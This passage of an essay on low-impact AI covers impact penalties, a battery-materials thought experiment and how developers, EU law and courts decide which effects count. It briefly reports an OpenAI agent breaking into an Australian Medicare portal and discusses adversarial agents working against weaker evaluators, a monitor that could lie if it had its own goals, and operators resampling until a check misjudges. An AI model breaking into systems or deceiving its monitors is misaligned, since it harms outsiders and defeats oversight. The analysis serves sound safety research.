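In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. Depending on the level, the agent earns points for building grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration.

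On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of a standard agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. It did less well at removing red cells, where it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state avoided many more there but earned less reward. But on the task with new cells, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

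When the researchers raised λ, the strength of the penalty, far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that if developers start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing and gradually reduce it until the AI becomes useful, one small reduction might take the AI straight from useless to dangerous.

The researchers could say the SafeLife agent had done well only because somebody had decided that green cells mattered, which the agent itself never learned. If the score had been based on yellow cells, the same behaviour might have looked better or worse.

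### Recent versions

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used AUP as one part of a larger system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that, under the paper's assumptions, the best strategy never sacrifices any of the four safety objectives to do better on the task.

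Nayebi's agent can't observe the whole world, so its impact penalty uses its beliefs. Let b be the probabilities it gives to possible states of the world before an action, and b′ the probabilities afterwards. With k auxiliary measures uᵢ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1/k) × Σ|E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where E is the average under those beliefs. Suppose one measure is whether the laboratory's backup power works, and another is whether people can still switch the agent off. If an action lowers the chance of working backup power from 90% to 70% and leaves the off-switch alone, the penalty is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1.

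A penalty based on averages can miss added risk. If a measure is certain to be 0.5 before an action and equally likely to be 0 or 1 afterwards, its average stays at 0.5 and the penalty is zero. In the one-round version, Nayebi also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so a change already under way could count against the agent.

The proofs don't require any particular auxiliary measures, so whoever builds the agent has to choose them. The design as a whole still depends on people, because the highest-ranked objective rewards the agent for waiting for a person's approval. Nayebi says that current techniques for estimating impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents that use tools for hours will need richer data.

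Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several evaluators, which might be smaller language models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the scores for that action and the scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each action, their method adjusts the strength of the penalty:

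new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here η is the size of the adjustment, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept, and ℓ measures how bad the latest outcome was, from 0 to 1. If α is 5%, one bad outcome raises λ by as much as 19 good ones lower it.

They tried this on a modified set of programming tasks, where weaker evaluators constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. In a set of text adventure games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations without lowering reward. The rate of violations was close to the target in both tests. This removes some of the guesswork that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, but somebody still has to define a bad outcome. The adjustment also happens only after the outcome, which is too late if a single mistake would be catastrophic.

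*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalises only negative changes, an approach that Turner and colleagues had avoided because of the off-switch problem.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on side effects in language-model agents has tested how the agents behave, and less has gone into training them to avoid causing harm. One such test is *HarvestBench* (2026), which measures whether an agent will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when its task doesn't mention this harm. The agent has to recognise the harm without help, but the test's designers had already decided that animals' deaths count. They could just as easily have programmed a colour change as the side effect, but avoiding it would have been a strange test of safety.

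### Three battery materials

An invented example shows what we can and can't decide with a formula. Suppose the designer finds three solids that conduct lithium ions well enough for a battery. Each one changes the laboratory by 2 units, because staff have to make and test it, and the battery industry by 100 units, because factories will start using it. Material A has no other effect. Material B also produces 5 units of a toxic by-product. Material C also changes the battery's colour by 5 units, which harms nobody.

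| Proposal | Laboratory only | All effects | After subtracting shared effects | With toxicity weighted 1 and colour 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 102 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 107 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 107 | 5 | 0 |

If the developers count only effects on the laboratory, all three materials score the same, and the designer has no reason to avoid B. A similar problem arises if the developers exempt the system's output from the penalty, which Armstrong and Levinstein suggest as a way to get useful work out of a low-impact AI. The penalty would still discourage the AI from causing change by other routes, but Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the output itself could be very dangerous. The materials designer's output is a recipe, and B's by-product comes from following it, so the exemption would cover the by-product too.

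If the developers count all effects, the system scores best by proposing nothing, because that changes nothing. They could offer a reward of more than 102 units for a working battery. But a better battery would probably change the industry more, so they would have to keep raising the reward to stop the penalty from ruling out the best results.

Subtracting the effects that every adequate material shares solves this problem. It removes the 2 and the 100, leaving A at 0. The developers don't need to know that the effect on industry is 100, as long as it is the same for all three materials. But B and C still tie at 5. The last column separates them because it weights toxicity and ignores colour.

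Real effects rarely come in equal amounts, so a physical measure would usually break the tie, but not reliably in the right direction. If the developers measured by mass, the pigment on a million batteries could easily outweigh the toxin, and the rule would prefer B to C. Under AUP, the ranking would depend on the auxiliary goals, since goals about fish in a nearby river would count against B and goals about the colour of batteries would count against C. Measuring how strongly each substance binds to proteins might well give the right ranking here, but somebody would have to choose that measure, presumably because they care about poisoning.

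### Whether people can stay out of the rule

A defender of people-free rules could reply that there is no need to separate B from C, because a cautious rule would exclude both and leave A, with only a harmless battery of a different colour lost. This is a good reply whenever something like A exists, but it may not. If each adequate material independently has a 2% chance of having no extra effects, the chance of finding no such material is about 13% among 100 candidates and about 67% among 20. Without one, the laboratory would have to give up on the battery or accept some extra effect, and to accept one it would need a way to choose between B and C.

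The cautious rule also doesn't protect against a harm that all the solutions share. If A, B and C all gave off the same toxic dust, the rule would subtract the dust along with the effect on industry, and A would still score 0. Wentworth's fusion generator could pass in the same way if every simple design could also be used as a bomb.

Defenders can also say that people could set the weights before the system runs. The designer would receive a table with a 1 for toxicity and a 0 for colour, and would multiply each side effect by its weight. It wouldn't need information about why people object to poison. People care much more about some states of the world than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest something similar, with weights that developers learn from human feedback. If the developers then froze the weights, the designer would get only the numbers, and no continuing feedback from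 which it could learn about the raters.

Even a frozen table represents a preference, so it could count as a very small human model. But two weights that can each be 0 or 1 carry at most two bits, so the table contains almost nothing that would help the designer win a reviewer's approval, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry.

A bigger problem is that the developers may leave a harmful effect out of the table. They could instead use a whitelist, giving every effect a weight of 1 until people have judged it harmless. This combines both defences. The rule would reject C until somebody had approved the pigment.

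The example might seem to support three separate claims: that the system needs a model of humans, that the rule must mention people, and that the rule's authors must use human judgement. It supports some of these better than others.

It doesn't show that the system needs a human model, since the designer can use the table to tell B from C. But the example takes the amounts as given, and somebody has to predict them. How much toxic by-product B causes depends on how many batteries people make, so a designer that made its own forecast would need some model of buyers and manufacturers. People or a separate program could make the forecast instead.

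It also doesn't show that the rule must mention people. The table can list B's by-product and C's pigment as chemicals, with a number for each. A rule against "anything that harms human health" would be shorter and would cover unlisted compounds, but a person or program would have to work out what harms health.

The example does support the claim that human judgement is needed, at least for a rule that rejects B and allows C. The two materials score the same until somebody decides that poison matters and colour doesn't. The cautious rule also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether avoiding B is worth losing C and which materials are good enough to include in the comparison.

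The best evidence against this claim is AUP's success with random goals, since nobody told those agents what to protect. But it shows only that random goals can overlap with what people care about in those small worlds. Somebody would have to compare the results in a battery factory with what people there care about to find out whether they overlap there too.

C's weight of 0 is also a judgement, and it could be wrong. If firefighters used a casing's colour to recognise batteries that react badly with water, changing the colour could kill someone.

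## Who decides which effects count

Whoever gives the battery casing's colour a weight of zero decides for the firefighters that colour doesn't matter. AI developers, the companies that run their systems, journals, funders, legislators and courts all make such decisions. They use different tests, and each leaves out effects that another would include.

### Thresholds that developers set

Developers of the most advanced models set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which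 means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that people couldn't already cause with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Suppose the materials designer's best electrolyte slowly poisons 300 factory workers. The route to harm is plausible, and somebody could probably design a test for it. But the harm fails the other three of the five criteria because 300 is well short of thousands, people could already poison workers with known compounds, and a factory that notices in time can stop using it. The framework therefore wouldn't track this risk, though OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms and wouldn't necessarily ignore the workers.

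A fast factoring method could easily do severe enough harm, but it might not reach a threshold either. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. A prover with no network access that returned a factoring proof would have done neither, even if thieves could use the proof to read a large share of the world's encrypted traffic. Persuasion isn't one of the three categories OpenAI tracks, although manipulation was one of Kumar and Garrabrant's main worries.

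The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. The criticism is fair, but a company can't test a threshold unless it names something specific, and a vaguer threshold would be easier to argue away when a release was due.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI decided to release the model but initially limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then expand access for people defending computer systems.

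The restrictions also have effects. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that people using ChatGPT may get a chance to review the flagged action, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops. If a hospital loses a week of security repairs this way, the boundary itself has caused a downstream effect that the threshold doesn't measure.

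### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop and deploy a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

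Urbina's program, which proposed thousands of toxic molecules in an afternoon, would probably cross neither threshold. It would give a novice a list of molecules but no help with making or spreading them. For the expert team, it would do only the first of several steps, because Anthropic's description also includes testing the agent, preparing it for use and dispersing it. Few chemical weapons could plausibly kill as many people as a pandemic, so the higher threshold may in practice apply mostly to biology. OpenAI similarly uses biological tests as its indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a materials-design system with no knowledge of biology would score close to zero on them, however good it was at finding poisons.

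Another Anthropic threshold fits the designer better. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, and energy is one of the company's examples. A system that made decades of progress on batteries in a year might qualify. However, under this policy Anthropic currently evaluates this ability only in AI research, not in energy, because AI research is easier to assess and automating it could speed up everything else.

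These documents also specify who interprets the thresholds. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose.

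The same companies can change the thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached the limits. OpenAI then judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical. A revision can be justified, since a threshold written before anyone has seen a capability is partly a guess. But a company can also rewrite a threshold because it finds it inconvenient. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

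Developers' choices matter beyond their own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

### Operators, journals and funders

An operator, such as a battery company that runs the materials designer, makes narrower choices. It decides how well an electrolyte must conduct, how much it may cost and which tests a sample has to pass. If nobody at the company adds a test for toxic dust, the dust doesn't count, and no threshold set by the developer will change that. The operator knows much more than the developer about its own factory, but it profits from the battery and doesn't bear all the harm.

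Reviewers of scientific papers have a better record of asking what a result could do. In 2011, two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. A US biosecurity advisory board first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that would let others repeat the work. About three months later, after considering revised manuscripts and new information, the board supported publishing both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Experts who had read the same paper and heard the same briefings disagreed, partly because they had to guess who would use the information and for what.

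Funders can consider effects while the experiment can still be changed, but journals see the paper only after the experiment is done. A 2024 US policy required this kind of early review for certain biological research, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

Mathematics has much less security review before publication. In 1981, a study group in the United States recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them, but mathematicians in other fields don't normally ask anyone whether a theorem is safe to publish. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts itself, so no journal had the chance to hold them back. When it wanted advice about its Yang-Mills proof, the reviewers were physicists who first had to decide whether the proof was right. Anthropic came closer to a security review when it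 voluntarily showed its lattice papers to outside cryptographers.

### Definitions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out which uses and effects matter legally. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text as of July 27, 2026, including the latest amendments.

A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. For the prover, the intended purpose might be finding proofs of statements in Lean. If the provider also uses a brochure to recommend it for certifying brakes, that use becomes part of the purpose. The provider therefore sets this boundary by what it writes, much as an operator writes a scope for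 an agent.

The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Since Urbina's team published its study in 2022, a company that sells software for designing molecules would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a customer using it to design poisons.

But this definition is about how people use the system, and the harm may come from how they use its output. A mathematician who asks the prover for a proof about factoring is using it as intended. If a thief then uses the proof to read hospital records, the thief has misused the theorem but may never have used the prover. A factory that makes a toxic electrolyte from the designer's recipe hasn't misused anything. A court or regulator might read the definition more broadly, but its plain wording doesn't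 easily cover harm from a correct result.

These two definitions matter most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Theorem proving and materials design aren't on its list of high-risk uses, though a system built for either could still qualify as part of a regulated product. An operator can also move a system into that class. For example, a company that screens CVs with a general-purpose assistant could become the provider of a high-risk system even if the assistant's maker forbids that use, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. A prover built on a general-purpose model could presumably read CVs too. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the duties for the listed uses begin on December 2, 2027, and those for some systems meant for public authorities begin on August 2, 2030.

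"Systemic risk" comes closer to counting effects directly. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely through the products and services built on a model. Applying that list requires some idea of what people need and value.

However, the definition applies only to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Suppose two provers find the same fast factoring method. The first runs on a leading general-purpose model, so the risk may count as systemic. The second has learned only formal mathematics and can do nothing else, so the risk falls outside the definition, even though the consequences for RSA are the same. It usually makes sense to regulate more capable models more strictly,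 but here limiting what a system knows would also remove a legal reason to examine the effects of its results.

### The exemption for scientific research

Many confined systems could fall outside the Act. It does not apply to AI systems or models, "including their output", developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If a university builds a prover only to do mathematics, both the prover and its proofs are exempt, even a proof that breaks a cipher, because the exemption depends on the system's purpose and not on what its results can do.

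The words "sole purpose" make the exemption narrow for companies. Recital 25 in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the AI Act Explorer) treats scientific research separately from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until somebody puts the system into service or on the market. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for definitions in the EU's chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes pilot plants and improvements to full-scale production.

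Pistillo writes about AI that companies use to develop more AI, but his comparison also fits the materials designer well. A laboratory that makes a few grams of each crystal to learn why some conduct better looks like it is doing scientific research. A manufacturer that uses the same designer to find an electrolyte for next year's battery is developing a product, even if its chemists do much the same work, so the research exemption probably doesn't cover the designer in that case.

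Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers a prover that a university builds purely for mathematics but runs on a general-purpose model trained by somebody else. Only the system has a single scientific purpose. The exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the word "or" could allow one to be exempt without the other. The answer affects most of the strongest provers, because they are built this way.

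Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* describes researchers' requests for more detail on how the exemption works in practice, particularly in early medical research. For now, anyone applying the exemption to a theorem prover has to argue from its wording.

### What a court would call foreseeable

If somebody is harmed and sues, a court may have to decide which effects the developer is liable for. In common-law countries, a careless person is generally liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen.

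Two cases about one fire show how much a decision about which effects count can depend on the evidence. In 1951, a ship called the Wagon Mound spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire, damaging a wharf and two ships. The wharf's owners sued, but in 1961 the final court of appeal held that those responsible for the ship didn't have to pay for the fire, because they couldn't reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owner of the damaged ships sued separately, with different evidence, and won in 1966. The court decided that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire and should not have ignored it.

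A developer who released the materials designer would face the same sort of argument about what a competent chemist would have expected. The developer would struggle to defend the thallium recipe, because chemists know that thallium is poisonous, but could more easily defend a new compound, at least the first time it hurt someone.

Courts also ask whether someone else's free choice came between the careless act and the harm. If it did, the first person is often no longer responsible. A thief who reads stolen hospital records has made such a choice, so whoever carelessly published the factoring method could argue that the thief alone is to blame. But this argument is weaker when the choice was very likely. In 1970, Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable after young offenders slipped away from their supervisors on an island and damaged a yacht while trying to escape,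 because boys escaping from an island might be expected to steal a boat.

Both tests require a view of how people behave. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the underlying reasoning into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Say that screening the designer's proposals for poisons costs $1 million and that a misused proposal would do $500 million of damage. If the chance of misuse is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer should pay for the screening. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer can reasonably skip it. Chemistry can help with L, but P is mostly a forecast of what customers and criminals will do.

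Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for defective products even if they weren't careless, has the same problem. Under a 2024 EU directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, software can be a defective product, but whether it is defective depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's preamble also excludes pure information, so the directive would cover a poisonous battery but probably not a published proof.

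Lawyers, engineers and judges can still forecast what people will do, so the designer itself doesn't have to. The earlier distinction between what a system knows and what the people who write its rule must judge still holds.

### Fixing the boundary in advance

Some people want those who will answer for the consequences to decide, before the system runs, which effects count. Kumar and Garrabrant's idea of an independent audit gives them a good argument. A system that judges its own downstream effects has to predict what readers, buyers and criminals will do, so it needs the model of human behavior that confinement was meant to leave out. It could also use that model to make its proposals look harmless. With a fixed list of tests, the people who wrote the list can check the results without relying on the system's judgment, and everyone knows who is responsible if the list was wrong.

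Others reply that nobody can list the relevant effects in advance. Hardy couldn't predict the uses of number theory, and Wentworth's user didn't think to ask whether a fusion generator could become a bomb. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. If designers can't foresee the effects of new science, either review must continue after release or the system must help people foresee them.

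OpenAI seems to be moving its general-purpose models towards the second option. In the October update to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asks them to understand what people intend and value and to minimise harm (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). This is close to what Wentworth wants and almost the opposite of STEM AI. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

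How much continued review can achieve depends on what the system makes. A new material spreads slowly because somebody has to build a factory to produce it. The first tonne of a toxic electrolyte will harm fewer people than the thousandth, so inspectors have time to find the problem and stop production. EU chemicals law already works somewhat like this, since it requires more safety data as the quantity of a substance grows. A proof can reach everyone who wants it within a day, and nobody can recall it. If a proof showed how to break a cipher, later review would help people replace the cipher but would not protect messages that thieves had already copied. The case for deciding in advance is therefore much stronger for the theorem prover, even though the uses of a theorem are often harder to predict than those of a battery.

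Yudkowsky's fictional engineers also want everything the AI designs to contain an off-switch, so that people can stop it after release and it will have little further effect. This would make later review more useful. It might work for a machine, and a battery company could at least agree to a recall, but it is hard to imagine what an off-switch for a theorem would be.

### A separate component that answers yes or no

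The same story contains a compromise between the two positions. The part of the AI that looks for solutions considers only its immediate task. A separate part then examines the finished solution and gives only a yes or no answer to a question such as "Does this one-day solution have effects over the next year?" A yes warns the operators, and the solution-finder never uses the answer to choose or improve its output.

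Because the questioner doesn't design anything, Yudkowsky thinks it can safely have somewhat more freedom to reason, including about the more distant future. A questioner paired with a materials designer could know about factories, customers and poisons while the designer still knew only about crystals. This division offers a machine's help to those who think designers can't foresee everything, without giving the materials designer the models of people that others fear.

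The question needs careful wording. Every useful electrolyte changes the battery industry within a few years, so a questioner that looks for any long-range effect will always answer yes. Yudkowsky's engineers therefore ask which effects would follow from any way of doing the task. After setting those aside, the operators still have to tell the questioner whether to warn about a change of colour. They must also choose how far ahead it should look, since a questioner in 1940 could have correctly answered that number theory would have no military use within a year.

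The operators can also undo the separation accidentally. Suppose the questioner wrongly clears 1% of harmful designs. If the operators drop the project after the first warning, a harmful design has a 1% chance of getting through. If they request another design after each warning, and all the designs are harmful, the chance that at least one of the first 50 gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Even though the designer learns nothing from the warnings, the operators are searching for a design that the questioner misjudges. This is another case of the outer loop. The remedy is to limit the number of attempts and have people investigate each warning.

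A yes-or-no answer is hard to use for manipulation because it leaves no room for an argument. The questioner could still give a wrong answer on purpose if it had goals of its own. Operators could test it on old cases with known consequences, such as leaded petrol, but only if those cases weren't in its training data, and a questioner that knows enough about the world to be useful has probably read about leaded petrol.

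### People outside the contract

A contract between a developer and a battery company can specify who pays if the electrolyte fails. The workers, firefighters and people living downstream of the factory haven't signed it and usually have no say in its terms. The same was true of the Australian officials whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into.

The law gives outsiders a remedy mainly after they have been harmed. In a 1932 case, a Scottish woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that, she said, contained a decomposing snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. Britain's highest court decided that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to avoid harming people whom it ought to have in mind. This let people sue without a contract, but only for harm the manufacturer should have foreseen. Harm to a factory worker is much easier to foresee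 than harm to a patient whose records a thief decrypts ten years after a mathematician publishes a proof.

The EU AI Act gives outsiders a little more. It applies to "affected persons" in the EU, although Article 3 does not define the phrase. According to their titles in the AI Act Explorer, Articles 85 and 86 provide a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of individual decisions. A complaint could help a town with a polluted river if somebody had broken the Act. The right to an explanation better suits a person whom an AI system rejected for a job, because nobody made an individual decision about the town. Neither right applies if the system is exempt as scientific research.

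Under their own procedures, developers mostly consult experts. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. It chooses them for their knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities, with the approval of its trust. This is a sensible way to find people who can spot a misleading evaluation, but they are unlikely to know how firefighters recognise a burning battery.

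The battery company could publish the designer's table of weights before any factory used a new material and give the people affected a few months to object. A fire brigade might then notice that the table gives colour a weight of zero. The prover's operators couldn't ask everyone who relies on RSA whether to release a factoring method without also telling thieves that it exists.
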